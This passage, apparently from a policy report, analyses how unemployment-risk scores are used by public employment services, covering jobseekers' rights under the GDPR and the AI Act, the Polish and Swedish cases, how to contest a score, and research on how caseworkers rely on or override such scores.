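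Cases in which the caseworker knew something important that the model did not would help to distinguish a caseworker who follows the score from one who weighs it carefully. If Marta has a firm job offer for next month and the caseworker sends her to intensive counselling anyway because of her score of 0.62, the caseworker is probably following the score. If so, the SCHUFA test would be met, and Marta could demand the same explanation as Nadia. If the caseworker was careful, she could not demand it under Article 15(1)(h), even though the score may have had some influence.

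The agency needs evidence on this question, because the GDPR requires it to be able to demonstrate compliance. A rule that staff must make the decisions is not enough. Denmark has such a rule for its municipalities, which run much of the country's employment support. They may use AI to profile people and suggest measures, but AI may not make decisions, according to *Ny AI-hjemmel til kommunernes behandling af personoplysninger i beskæftigelsesindsatsen*, a presentation by KL, the municipalities' association. After SCHUFA, whether a municipality respects that limit depends on how its caseworkers use the suggestions.

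### The right to an explanation under the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that an organisation takes on the basis of output from certain high-risk AI systems, whether or not the decisions are automated. It applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person subject to it considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. If the person asks, the organisation that uses the system must explain clearly what role the system played in the procedure and what the main elements of the decision were. For Marta, that organisation is the employment service, not the company that built the model.

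Article 86 requires less explanation than Dun & Bradstreet does. Marta would learn that her caseworker had seen a score of 0.62 and what it was for, but Article 86 does not expressly entitle her to know how her age or occupation affected it. The article also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it will mainly help jobseekers when the caseworker, rather than the score, determines the decision.

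Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses but does not name jobseeker profiling. The closest entry covers systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential public assistance benefits and services, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. The Act's preamble mentions protection in case of loss of employment. A model used to help decide who gets a place on a programme or loses benefits very probably falls under this entry. A score that only determines who gets an early interview is harder to place, since everyone remains eligible. The entry on employment concerns recruitment and the management of workers, so it fits an employer's software better than an agency's risk score.

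Developers can argue that some systems on the list pose no significant risk, for example because they only carry out a preparatory task. Systems that profile people cannot use this exception. But the Act does not cover rules written entirely by people, so a hand-made points system like Catalonia's probably falls outside it.

The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. The Commission originally proposed delaying the sections that classify systems as high-risk and set out the resulting duties, but not Article 86. A jobseeker might try to use the article earlier, but would probably be told that no system counts as high-risk yet. Public authorities also have until August 2030 to make older systems comply, unless they significantly change the design,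 so the tools that agencies use today may be among the last to be covered.

The Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR. The Austrian data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde) expects negotiations to take at least two to three years (*DSB Newsletter Nr. 03/25*, 2025), so Articles 15 and 22 are likely to stay as they are for some time.

### The Swedish inspection

Sweden may provide the next test of how these rules apply to a system in daily use. In November 2026 the data-protection authority, IMY, announced an inspection of the tool that supports decisions about the successor to Prepare and Match. Kollega's *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI-profilering* (2026) lists its five questions:

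- Is the use of the system lawful?
- Is it necessary?
- How does the system work?
- Does it involve automated decision-making?
- Have jobseekers been told how the agency uses their data?

IMY acted on tips from the public and the media. The newspaper Aftonbladet had reported that jobseekers did not learn that the tool had profiled them, that caseworkers did not know how it worked and that lawyers at the agency had resigned in protest. Arbetsförmedlingen describes the tool on its website, but a jobseeker cannot learn from a general page whether the agency has used it in her case. Linn Sandmark, a head of unit at IMY, said that jobseekers need to understand how the agency processes their data when it uses AI in matters that greatly affect their lives (Lund, 2026, *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI*).

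The inspection was due to start on 24 November, when six IMY staff would spend a day at the agency to see the system working and question technicians, lawyers and managers. They planned to interview caseworkers online in the following weeks (Wallenrud, 2026, *Kritiserade AI-algoritmen granskas*). The caseworkers' answers matter most for the question about automated decisions. Officially, caseworkers have made their own overall assessment since 2023, and IMY can now find out whether they do so in practice. IMY had published no findings by early December 2026.

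If IMY finds that the tool does take the decisions, the agency will be in a different position from AMS, because Swedish administrative law expressly allows authorities to decide automatically. The dispute would then be about whether the law contains enough safeguards. The tool also uses information about disabilities, and the GDPR sets stricter conditions for automated decisions that use health data. A new data-protection law for the agency may not settle the matter. IMY objected that the proposal did not define the "labour-market policy activities" it was meant to cover, which would make it hard for the agency and the people affected to tell what the law permitted.

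### What is left when a person decides

The table shows what a jobseeker can ask for, depending on how the agency reached its decision.

| Rule | When it applies | What the jobseeker can get |
|---|---|---|
| National duty to give reasons | Usually when there is a formal decision | The rules and the main facts behind it |
| GDPR, general right of access | Whenever the agency holds data about the person | The recorded data and the score |
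| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | When the score decides, or the caseworker draws strongly on it | How the person's data led to the result, and what follows from it |
| AI Act, Article 86 | When a decision with serious effects uses a high-risk system, even if a person decides; in practice probably from December 2027 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

These duties fall on the agency, but it can meet them only if its caseworkers have the time to examine a case, the authority to depart from the score and enough training to know when they should. The AI Act will require this for high-risk systems, and will require that the people overseeing them remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output. A caseworker who agrees with the score should still record what else they considered, because a note reading "score 0.62, recommendation accepted" would be good evidence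 that the caseworker had relied on the score alone.

Marta has no access to such evidence beyond her own file. To claim an explanation of the model's logic, she would have to argue that her caseworker drew strongly on the score, but the agency holds the records of how often caseworkers depart from it. A data-protection authority can demand those records and question the staff, as IMY planned to do, but an individual jobseeker cannot.

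The rules also give agencies an incentive to show that their caseworkers really decide, because an agency that does so avoids the prohibition in Article 22, and with it the duty to explain how the model works. Marta may then receive her data, her score and a paragraph about the caseworker's "overall assessment". She could check that the agency has recorded her as a bookkeeper, but would not learn that her age had raised her score more than anything else.

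## Contesting a score

Nadia has until 2 March to report a mistake in the facts behind her score of 35%. She may also object that the agency overlooked something, that her age should not count against her, that the 30% threshold is arbitrary, or that a forecast should not decide who has to attend a programme. The table shows what she would need to know for each objection and who could act on it.

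| Objection | What the jobseeker needs to know | Who can answer | What changes if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact on file is wrong | The recorded facts, and the score with the correct one | The caseworker, who can correct the file and rerun the model | This person's score, and perhaps the decision |
| A relevant fact is missing | Which facts the model uses and what it predicts | Someone with the power to depart from the score | The decision about this person |
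| A feature should not count, or not this much | How the feature affects everyone's scores, and why developers included it | The developers and managers responsible for the model, an equality body or a court | The model, and with it many people's scores |
| The threshold or rule is unjustified | Who chose it, for what reason and with what effect | The agency's management, the ministry or a court | The treatment of everyone near the threshold |
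| A score should not decide this at all | The purpose of the system, its legal basis and the alternatives | Parliament, the government or a court | Whether the agency uses scores for this purpose |

A local explanation, such as the list of facts in Nadia's letter, helps her notice that a fact is wrong or missing. It hardly helps her dispute the threshold or the use of scores, because it doesn't justify either.

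### Correcting the entry

The entry "no written German" is wrong. It dates from Nadia's first registration eleven years ago, and she has since passed an advanced German exam. She calls her caseworker in time and sends the certificate.

The letter gave a score of 27% for someone who can write German. That score assumed an ordinary level, which is the reference level and so contributes nothing. The model subtracts a further 0.10 for an advanced certificate.

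| Item | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −1.50 | −1.50 |
| Age 52 | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| Insured income of 6,800 francs | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Written German | +0.40 | −0.10 |
| Experience in the jobs sought | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Total log-odds | −0.60 | −1.10 |
| Risk | 35% | 25% |

Nadia's total has gone from 0.25 above the threshold to 0.25 below it. The caseworker cancels the decision, as the letter promised.

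Nadia did not have to question the model to win. Freiesleben, Meding and König argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) that an agency that trusts its model has to accept the result it gives for the correct facts. They recommend showing people the data held about them and letting them try a limited number of other values in the model.

They also distinguish contestation from recourse, which means changing one's situation to get a better result. Nadia contested her score, because she showed that the agency had been wrong about her German rather than improving it in response to the letter.

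A jobseeker who wants a place on the programme has a reason not to report an error, because they would lose the place if the correction lowered their score to 25%. The agency could avoid this by letting people keep a place it has already offered them. It should also find out how the error in Nadia's record arose. If its software copies old language entries into every new registration, other people are attending the programme by mistake, and Nadia's phone call has not corrected their records.

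### Adding a fact the model does not use

Suppose the language entry had been right, but Nadia had signed a contract for a job starting in May. The model has no field for future jobs, so rerunning it would not help. Someone would have to judge how the contract affects the forecast, which is easy in this case because a signed contract makes long-term unemployment very unlikely.

Freiesleben and colleagues call such a fact overruling evidence. They prove that considering more evidence cannot increase the expected number of wrong decisions if the predictions make the best possible use of it. People do not always use evidence that well. A caseworker might give too much weight to a former colleague's vague promise of work, or too little to a real offer. The burden also shifts to the jobseeker, who has to explain why the new fact matters enough to change the decision.

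Nadia's caseworker cannot make exceptions to the 30% rule, so the contract would have to go to a reviewer who can. If no reviewer has that power, even conclusive evidence about Nadia will not change the decision, and she can only challenge the rule.

### "I am not like the others"

Now suppose every fact in the letter is right and Nadia has no job offer. She writes to the agency that she is not like the others, that she is determined and will find work.

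Nadia may well be right, as about 65 of every 100 people with her score would be. But all 65 could have written the same letter, and so could many of the other 35. The agency already knew that most people at 35% would be fine when it required everyone scoring 30% or more to attend. Her objection fails because she has not given the agency any fact that distinguishes her from other people with the same record.

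The agency's decision can follow correctly from Nadia's record and the threshold even if the prediction about her turns out to be wrong, which nobody can know in March. The reviewer should explain this instead of replying that the model predicts better than she does. Before rejecting her objection, the reviewer should ask what makes her different. If she mentions two job interviews next week, that is a missing fact to add to her record, but if she means that it is unfair to oblige people who will probably find work anyway, she is disputing the rule.

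She could also ask whether another model would have put her on the same side of the threshold. Developers make some choices for no strong reason, such as how to divide incomes into bands, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but score the same person differently. Suppose the agency builds 20 such models, and 14 put Nadia above the 30% threshold and 6 below. Whichever side is correct for someone with her record, at least 6 of the 20 models are wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues show that if the agency's own model is effectively a random pick from such models, it has at least about a 30% chance of putting her on the wrong side.

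They consider this a reason to contest the decision. It is a good reason for the agency to look at Nadia's case more closely, but it does not settle the matter, since most of the models still put her above the threshold. An agency that publishes such figures would need a rule for cases where the models disagree, such as making the programme voluntary.

### Disputing a feature

Nadia learns from her letter that her age raised her score. Without the 0.60 for age, her risk would be 23%, but she cannot simply demand that the agency use this figure. If the developers removed age and fitted the model again, other features that go with age, such as length of experience, would take over part of its effect. Nobody can tell her what her score would be until the developers refit the model, which would change everyone else's score too.

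She may also find it odd that a good salary raised her risk. Freiesleben and colleagues show that such a surprise is weak evidence against a decision, though legal scholars have suggested that people can use it to challenge one. Even if Nadia's intuition about salaries is right, its conflict with LIME's output shows at most that the model is inaccurate for some records similar to hers, as most models are. The decision about her can still be correct.

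A local explanation is therefore only a starting point for this objection. She would also need the curve for the whole feature, the developers' reasons for including that feature and a comparison with a model that leaves it out. Few jobseekers could assess this material alone. In Denmark, for example, the complaint about the use of jobseekers' origin came from the Institute for Human Rights.

### Explaining and justifying

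Nadia's caseworker can explain why the 30% rule applies to her, since 35 is more than 30. But this gives her no reason to think 30% is the right threshold. The computer scientists Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer argue that explaining algorithmic decisions is not enough to make them legitimate, and that people must also be able to demand a justification and contest the decision. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) summarises their argument. It also cites *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026), which develops the distinction between an explanation, which describes how someone reached a decision, and a justification, which gives reasons for accepting it.

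The letter starts to justify the rule by explaining that management chose the 30% threshold to match the number of places, but it does not explain why Nadia must attend. To judge whether the rule is reasonable, she would need to know whether the programme helps people with scores like hers and why the agency does not fill the places with volunteers. Her caseworker probably cannot tell her. If management raised the threshold to 36%, neither she nor anyone else with a score from 30% to 35% would have to attend.

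Henin and Le Métayer also designed Algocate, a tool that uses stated norms to produce arguments for and against a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues consider the idea sound but hard to implement, because someone would first have to write every norm in logical form and rank the strength of the arguments. An employment service could start with a page of plain text explaining why it chose the threshold.

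Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 14 experts from European universities and public institutions for *Two Means to an End Goal*, a study of how explanation and contestation are connected. Each online interview took about 90 minutes and had three parts. The experts sorted 40 cards, with phrases such as "requesting new decisions", into groups they chose themselves. They then discussed an algorithm that France's family benefits office uses to predict welfare fraud, and advised the office and a fictional recipient whom the algorithm had flagged. Finally, they commented on a map of 648 research papers.

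The researchers draw three distinctions from the interviews:

- **Descriptive and normative explanation:** how a system works, as opposed to the norms and reasons behind its decisions and its use.
- **Individual and collective contestation:** disputing a decision about oneself, as opposed to disputing a pattern of decisions together with others.
- **Judicial and non-judicial channels:** going to court, as opposed to using a mediator, an ombudsman or direct contact with staff.

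Nadia's phone call about her German was an individual, non-judicial challenge, and a descriptive explanation was enough for it. A challenge to the 30% rule needs a normative explanation and is better suited to a group, such as an association of unemployed people. Several experts thought that individual complaints would achieve little while the underlying policy still had problems. One said that the fictional recipient "doesn't stand a chance", because the chosen indicators were biased against people like her and she could hardly change them.

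The experts were pessimistic even though the fraud algorithm is a logistic regression, which is among the easiest models to explain. This supports the view that a readable model does not settle policy disputes. But none of the experts was interviewed as a benefit recipient, and they were discussing a system used to find people to investigate, so their pessimism applies more to France Travail's checks than to a wrong entry that a caseworker can correct over the phone.

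Some evidence also suggests that local explanations can lead people to object to more than their own result. *Two Means to an End Goal* cites one study in which participants who learned what would have changed the result noticed inconsistencies and challenged the system behind it. In another study it cites, explanations alone did not prompt participants to question the decision process as a whole.

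### Poland's secret formula

From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices assigned jobseekers profiles without explaining or justifying them. The software used 24 questions and answered eight of them from the register. The caseworker interviewed the jobseeker and chose the other 16 answers from fixed lists. Each answer or combination of answers scored between 0 and 8 points. The software combined the points into two measures, "distance from the labour market" and "readiness" to work, and recommended one of three profiles.

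The profile determined what help a person could get. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025) report in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* that people in profile II could apply for the widest range of programmes. Those in profile III no longer had to look for work, but they could not join any regular programme, and the special programmes meant for them were hardly available.

The ministry kept the scoring secret because it feared that jobseekers would learn which answers to give. The Panoptykon Foundation, a watchdog organisation, obtained the questionnaire and the formula after an administrative court ruled in 2016 that they were public information. They included details that people might have objected to. One question asked what the jobseeker could do to improve their chances, and a possible answer was "undertake work without a contract". Under the caseworkers' handbook, every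 answer except "I'm not prepared to do anything" counted as a sign of a good attitude, including this one, although Polish labour law requires a written contract.

Reports that the ministry later gave to researchers show that it set the boundaries between profiles by adjusting the formula to put 20% of people in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III, without any statistical analysis of what they needed. It later changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15%. The ministry expected this to affect the classification of more than a tenth of the registered unemployed, or "hundreds of thousands of people". Someone who moved to another profile as a result could not have found the reason by checking all 24 answers.

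In December 2016 the Polish Ombudsman challenged the system before the Constitutional Tribunal (Trybunał Konstytucyjny). According to the Tribunal's judgment, *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt K 53/16* (2018), the Ombudsman argued that a profile could exclude people from help that their local office was offering to others, and that they had no adequate way to appeal. Assigning a profile did not count as a formal decision, so offices did not have to give reasons that a court could examine, and the law set no time limit for handling complaints.

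The minister replied that using the help was voluntary, that jobseekers could ask for a new profile, and that an appeal body would have to judge a conversation nobody had recorded. The speaker of the lower house of parliament called profiling a technical step and said that people could appeal if an office struck them off the register, and that the appeal would cover the profiling too. On this view, jobseekers would have to lose their registration before a court could review their profile.

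The Tribunal ruled that the constitution did not require a separate appeal. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska nevertheless conclude in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling deprived jobseekers of a right of appeal. The Ombudsman won on another point, because Parliament had left the method of profiling to a ministerial regulation, whereas the constitution requires a statute to govern the collection of personal data. The Tribunal let the provision stay in force for another 12 months, and a new government withdrew profiling in 2019.

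The objection that brought down the system was therefore about who had the power to set the rules, and no jobseeker had to show that their own profile was wrong. The ruling did not address the formula's content. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur point out that the discrepancies between the law and the formula would have remained even if parliament had moved the list of data into a statute.

### Asking for a new assessment

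The minister's claim that jobseekers could ask for a new profile rested on one short rule. An office could reassess someone if their situation changed while they were following their action plan, and had to reassess them if the plan did not lead to a job within the set period.

On the day of the judgment, the Tribunal criticised this rule in a separate decision, *Postanowienie z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt S 3/18* (2018). The wording did not make clear whether a jobseeker could request a new assessment or had to wait for the office to act, so offices might treat people differently. Figures that Panoptykon collected from 35 offices in 2015 suggest that they did. Some changed profiles fairly often on the caseworker's initiative, and others almost never or only on written request. The Tribunal also found no rules on how jobseekers could see or correct their data.

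A clear right to request reassessment would have solved only part of the problem. The rule covered changes in a person's situation, not answers the caseworker had misunderstood in the first interview. Reassessment would also have used the same formula, with the same points and boundaries.

Nadia's agency would need separate procedures for changes in her circumstances and errors in her file. If she gets a new qualification in June, a new score from June is enough. If the file was wrong from the start, the agency should also reverse the consequences, for example by cancelling a penalty for missing a course she never had to attend. It should keep the old record and the model version so that a reviewer can reconstruct what happened. *Record Sufficiency* points out that nobody can contest a rule or an input that was never recorded.

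### Obstacles to objecting

The deadline to object can pass before a jobseeker has the information she needs. The agency may take a month to send Nadia a copy of her data, but her letter may give her only two weeks to object. The delay is worse where people must also request the reasons, as people refused a place on Sweden's Prepare and Match had to. An agency could count the deadline from the day the person receives both the reasons and the recorded facts, and postpone the programme while it checks a requested correction.

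Jobseekers may also be afraid to object, because the caseworker who hears the complaint may be the one who checks their job search and can report them for a sanction. In Poland, anyone who refused to be profiled lost their place on the register and could lose their public health insurance as a result. The Tribunal considered this penalty disproportionate given how weakly jobseekers were protected. The penalty applied only to refusing profiling, but a jobseeker who did not know the rules could easily have thought it also applied to disputing the result. A letter should therefore tell jobseekers plainly that reporting an error cannot lead to a sanction, and name someone other than their caseworker they can complain to.

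One expert in *Two Means to an End Goal* expected an agency that explained its decisions properly to be "submerged by requests and contestation". Sorting objections by type would reduce the work. Caseworkers can correct most wrong entries in a few minutes, and the agency can answer many complaints about the same threshold with one public justification. That leaves reviewers more time for objections about missing facts, which they have to judge case by case.

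A review achieves little if the reviewer just confirms the same 35% from the same file. To check whether an entry is wrong, the reviewer needs evidence from outside the file, such as Nadia's certificate. If a fact is missing, the reviewer could read the evidence and write down a first opinion before seeing the score. Neither precaution helps if Nadia objects to the threshold, because a reviewer who has to apply the 30% rule can only confirm that her score is above it. The agency should tell her this when she asks for a review, and tell her where she can challenge the rule.

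## How caseworkers weigh and discuss a score

Nadia's caseworker sees her score of 35% before she does, and has to judge how far to rely on it before discussing it with her. Someone can be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other, and a clear, friendly explanation doesn't help Nadia if nobody should have trusted the score.

### What caseworkers know and the model does not

A caseworker can improve on a score only by knowing something it leaves out. *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling* (Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn, 2024) compared three ways of choosing who gets counselling in Flanders: by algorithm, by caseworkers and by jobseekers themselves. Caseworkers appeared to have valuable information about people's job prospects beyond the risk score. But the algorithm selected only a small fraction of the people in the study, so this is better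 evidence that caseworkers can choose well themselves than that they can correct a score.

In *Predicting Re-Employment*, Van den Berg, Kunaschk and colleagues (2023) compared three forecasts for each of 1,158 newly unemployed people in Germany. Caseworkers recorded whether they expected the person to find a job within six months. About a month into unemployment, the jobseekers estimated their own chances as a percentage. The third forecast came from a random forest trained on the previous year's records. The researchers counted any estimate above 50% as a prediction that the person would find work.

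| Source of the forecast | Share expected to find a job | Share of forecasts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 67% | 64.7% |
| Jobseekers | almost 80% | 63.0% |
| Caseworkers | 53% | 59.7% |

Just over 53% of these people found a job. The caseworkers were almost exactly right about the total because their mistakes in the two directions cancelled out, but they were wrong about individuals more often than the others. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, and the comparison is a little unfair to the caseworkers, because they could answer only yes or no and usually did so before the people who found work fastest had left the register.

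Combining the forecasts worked better than using any one alone. The random forest alone accounted for 8.4% of the variation in who found work. Adding the caseworker's forecast raised this to 10.2%, adding the jobseeker's instead raised it to 13.0%, and adding both raised it to 14.0%. The best rule based on all three predicted a job only when both the random forest and the jobseeker did. It was right in 66.2% of cases, and the caseworker's forecast never changed its prediction. The sample was too small to test this rule on a new group.

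A caseworker who wants information the model lacks should therefore ask the jobseeker how long she expects to be out of work. A confident answer means little, since 48% of jobseekers in the study were completely certain they would find a job within six months. Only about a fifth put their chances at 50% or less, so a doubtful answer should shift the caseworker's estimate about four times as far as a confident one. But these jobseekers were talking to an independent survey company that promised confidentiality, and they may answer differently if the answer affects their support. Seidelin, Moreau and colleagues drew attention to the Danish model's reliance on jobseekers' own forecasts in *Auditing Risk Prediction of Long-Term Unemployment*.

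### How often caseworkers override

Caseworkers may not use extra information well. The largest body of evidence comes from Sweden, where Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, examined 130,705 decisions that 892 caseworkers made in 2022. The caseworkers used the old tool and saw only its recommendation, not the score behind it.

Caseworkers departed from the recommendation in 13.5% of cases, compared with 20% in Catalonia. They overrode 9% of recommendations to let someone search independently, but 54% of recommendations for a programme. The 54% figure may be too high. Rambjer had no direct record of most decisions and generally assumed that a person was searching independently if no programme had started within three months, so some apparent overrides may have been programmes that started late.

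Swedish jobseekers booked a meeting time without knowing which caseworker they would get. This made allocation close to random, so Rambjer could compare caseworkers who often overrode the tool with those who rarely did. At the average rate of overriding, jobseekers were about 1.4 percentage points less likely to have a full-time job within six months than if caseworkers had always followed the tool. After 12 months the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Only a fifth of caseworkers were better than the tool at picking out people who would find work without a programme, even though the tool performed so poorly that the agency replaced it in 2023.

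Caseworkers may have had other aims, such as choosing people who would benefit most from a programme. Rambjer considers this likely because the caseworkers' forecasts were better than chance. If they did try to choose those people, they do not seem to have succeeded, at least within the first year, judging by the employment figures.

The reasons caseworkers gave are more useful to other agencies than the average. They had to record one when they turned down a recommendation for job-search assistance, which means coaching by a private provider. Rambjer checked how many of the jobseekers left to search on their own found full-time work within six months. The table compares each group with an estimate of about 56% for jobseekers in general.

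| Recorded reason | Cases | Difference in employment, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Already has some work or will start a job soon | 1,164 | +23.5 |
| High chance of finding work, in the caseworker's opinion | 502 | +6.8 |
| Already gets help from an organisation that employers and unions fund | 295 | −16.5 |
| Sits on the board of a company | 448 | −17.5 |
| Does not want to take part | 195 | −32.0 |

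A definite fact, such as a job that starts next month, was a good reason to override the score. The caseworker's general impression was a much weaker reason, though it had some value. People who simply declined help did far worse than average, so a caseworker who accepts a refusal may leave someone who needs help without it. The figures for company board members and people already getting help do not show that the forecasts were bad, because those overrides were about eligibility. The comparison group is only a rough match, since people recommended for this assistance had usually been unemployed for at least six months.

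Override rates don't count the changes caseworkers make by altering the information a tool uses. Swedish caseworkers could also correct a jobseeker's details, run the tool again and accept the new recommendation, which changed the outcome without an override. Polish caseworkers chose most of the answers that went into a profile, so they too could influence it before the software calculated it.

### Why caseworkers go along with a score

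Caseworkers may accept a score because disagreeing with it is too much trouble. In Sweden, a special working group had to approve exceptions, which gave caseworkers a reason not to request them.

Poland is the best-known case of over-reliance, which means accepting a computer's result without enough scrutiny. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) studied how caseworkers there supervised the profiling algorithm. Sztandar-Sztanderska later presented the evidence of over-reliance in the seminar *Human in the loop: an unreliable protection against algorithmic harms* at the Austrian Academy of Sciences.

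Earlier research mostly attributed over-reliance to the limits of human thinking. *How Context Matters* (2025) uses the Polish case to argue that working conditions matter too, and groups them into policy, organisation, professional standards and technology. This fits what happened in Poland, where the ministry kept the scoring secret. Even caseworkers who thought more critically could not have pointed to the step where a profile had gone wrong.

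### Two Swiss trials

Caseworkers can also ignore a tool almost completely. In the first Swiss trial, *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) tested a system that helped caseworkers choose programmes for their clients. Half of the caseworkers in the pilot offices, picked at random, had the system but could still choose as they liked. J-PAL, a network that promotes randomised trials, reports in its summary, *Targeting Labor Market Programs to Jobseekers Who Need Them Most in Switzerland*, that the sample was 35,390 jobseekers and that the system did not affect which programmes caseworkers chose.

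In a 2007 version of the paper, Behncke, Frölich and Lechner concluded that caseworkers need stronger incentives to follow the system's advice. That would make sense if the advice was good, but hardly anyone followed it, so the trial could not establish whether it was.

In the Fribourg trial, caseworkers responded to the forecasts, but not as the canton had hoped. The canton wanted them to spend more time on people who were forecast to be unemployed for longer. After the first meeting, caseworkers estimated how long each person would be unemployed. For a random half of their clients, they then saw the model's forecast on a coloured "barometer". Arni and Schiprowski wrote the original report, and Arni and Körtner (2026) analysed the data on 3,183 jobseekers and 86 caseworkers in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*.

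Caseworkers instead spent more time on jobseekers with short forecasts. If the forecast was 90 days or less, caseworkers who saw it were more likely to hold a second meeting within a month, and these jobseekers found work sooner. People with long forecasts, whom the trial was meant to help, gained little or nothing.

Arni and Körtner suggest that caseworkers were afraid of being blamed. If someone with a 60-day forecast is still unemployed after six months, a supervisor may think the caseworker did too little, whereas the caseworker has an excuse if the forecast was long. The extra meetings were most common when the caseworker also expected a short spell, which is when more effort seems most likely to succeed. Caseworkers who saw no forecast did not favour such people. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the trial did not compare forecasts that supervisors could see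 with forecasts they could not.

The forecasts were too inaccurate to justify this much influence. They accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how long people were unemployed, while the caseworkers' own estimates accounted for 3.3%. Caseworkers underestimated the average spell by 82 days, compared with 65 for the model, but they were better at predicting which jobseekers would be unemployed longer. Many caseworkers had also refused to fill in the questionnaire that the model needed until their supervisors practically ordered them to. An agency should compare the accuracy of its model's forecasts with that of its own caseworkers' estimates before it tells them to trust a score.

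### Do explanations improve the judgement?

Neither Swiss trial tested whether giving caseworkers the reasons for a score would help. The usual argument for giving reasons is that they help caseworkers catch bad scores, but they can also make a bad score more convincing. For example, if the explanation of Nadia's score wrongly lists "no written German", her caseworker may discover the error by asking her about it, or may find the reason plausible and trust the score more without checking.

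*Algorithmic Long-Term Unemployment Risk Assessment in Use* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2020) used several methods to study how caseworkers in Portugal perceived and used a risk score, and described how complicated it was to realise the promised benefits in a public agency. In a later Portuguese study, *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2021), caseworkers saw explanations during their normal work. The explanations made them slightly more confident in their final decisions but had a negligible effect on the quality of the decisions.

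An average close to zero can hide harm in some cases. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) analyses what appears to be the same trial. It names the country only as an EU member, but the screens are in Portuguese and two of the researchers worked on both papers. The trial ran in six job centres from October 2019 to June 2020. All the caseworkers saw a probability and a rating of low, medium or high risk. The 79 caseworkers in three of the centres also saw six features selected using SHAP, while the 77 in the other three did not. For a high rating, these were the six features that had raised the predicted risk most. Caseworkers could keep the rating or replace it, and the researchers later checked which jobseekers had become long-term unemployed.

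The model tended to give higher ratings to people with a college education, whereas caseworkers tended to lower these people's ratings. Wan and colleagues looked at 5,728 cases that the model had rated as high-risk. When college education was among the six features listed, caseworkers who could see the list made the right final assessment about 14 percentage points less often than those who could not. In the other cases, the gap was 3.5 points. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022), an earlier paper from the project, also reported that explanations let decision-makers' existing beliefs influence their decisions.

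Most of the harm came when caseworkers changed the rating, and the list did not help them find the scores that needed correcting. Wan and colleagues think the disputed feature distracted caseworkers from everything else about the person, though they did not measure attention. Explanations may also be too persuasive. When caseworkers kept a high rating with college education on the list, seeing the list made them more confident but not more accurate.

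With only six centres, a difference between the centres could be mistaken for an effect of the explanations. This is less likely because the difference would have to matter much more for cases where the list included college education than for other cases. The result also depends on the caseworkers having been wrong about graduates. In another agency, the same belief might be right and the model wrong, so the same list might improve decisions.

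These results are a reason to prepare caseworkers before showing them explanations. The agency can check its records to see which features caseworkers tend to dispute, and discuss the evidence on those features in training. It should also tell caseworkers how their past decisions turned out, which nobody did in this trial.

The trial did not include planted errors, so it cannot show how often an explanation helps someone notice a wrong entry. The case for explanations is strongest for such errors, because a caseworker can check an entry by asking the jobseeker. It is much harder for a caseworker to judge in a single meeting whether a degree should raise a person's risk.

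### Talking to Nadia about her score

None of these studies recorded what caseworkers then told jobseekers about their scores, so the following conversation is an untested suggestion. Suppose the entry about Nadia's German is correct and she meets her caseworker before the letter goes out. The caseworker has read the file and formed a view. Only a reviewer can make exceptions to the 30% rule.

The caseworker tells Nadia, "Your score is 35%, and everyone with 30% or more has to go on a job-search programme. Out of 100 people with your score, about 35 are on benefits every month for a year and the other 65 are not." Nadia asks what counted against her. "The computer used four things. Your age and the fact that you can't write German raised the score. Your old salary raised it a little, and your experience lowered it. Is any of that wrong?"

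Nadia says it is all correct, but asks why a good salary should count against her. "I don't know, and we can't find out from the computer," the caseworker says. "In the past, people who earned 6,800 francs were slightly more likely to be on benefits for the whole year than similar people who earned 6,000."

The caseworker then asks about things the model leaves out. "It has no information about your health, the people you know or how you come across in an interview. Is there anything I should know?" Nadia mentions a former colleague who has promised to ask about a job at her new firm. The caseworker replies, "That might lead to a job, but there's no vacancy yet, so it doesn't change my view. If you get an offer, call me and I'll send it to the reviewer."

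"So you agree with the computer?" Nadia asks. "I more or less agree. I think you'll probably find something within the year, because you have the right experience. But most of the jobs I've seen in your field this month ask for written German, so I wouldn't call the risk small. I know that from my own work, because the computer's score doesn't include job adverts."

### Reasons the model did not use

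The question about the salary is the hardest for the caseworker to answer. "I don't know" sounds weak, and the Estonian caseworkers avoided mentioning predictions they could not explain. The caseworker may be tempted to reply, "You're probably holding out for your old pay."

But the model has no information about what pay Nadia would accept. The caseworker would be turning a pattern among past jobseekers into an accusation against her. Nadia might defend herself against something that played no part in her score, or take a badly paid job to correct the impression. If the remark got into her file, a colleague checking her job search might treat it as fact. The caseworker can instead ask Nadia what salary she is looking for.

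An invented reason can also sound plausible but be wrong. Suppose a 23-year-old Swiss jobseeker without children has a very low score, and the caseworker explains that employers like young people. According to Arni and Körtner, people under 25 without children can claim only 200 working days of benefits, or a little over nine months. Räz counts people as long-term unemployed only after 12 months of benefits, so this jobseeker will normally not count even without finding a job. The caseworker's explanation would reassure someone who may be about to run out of money.

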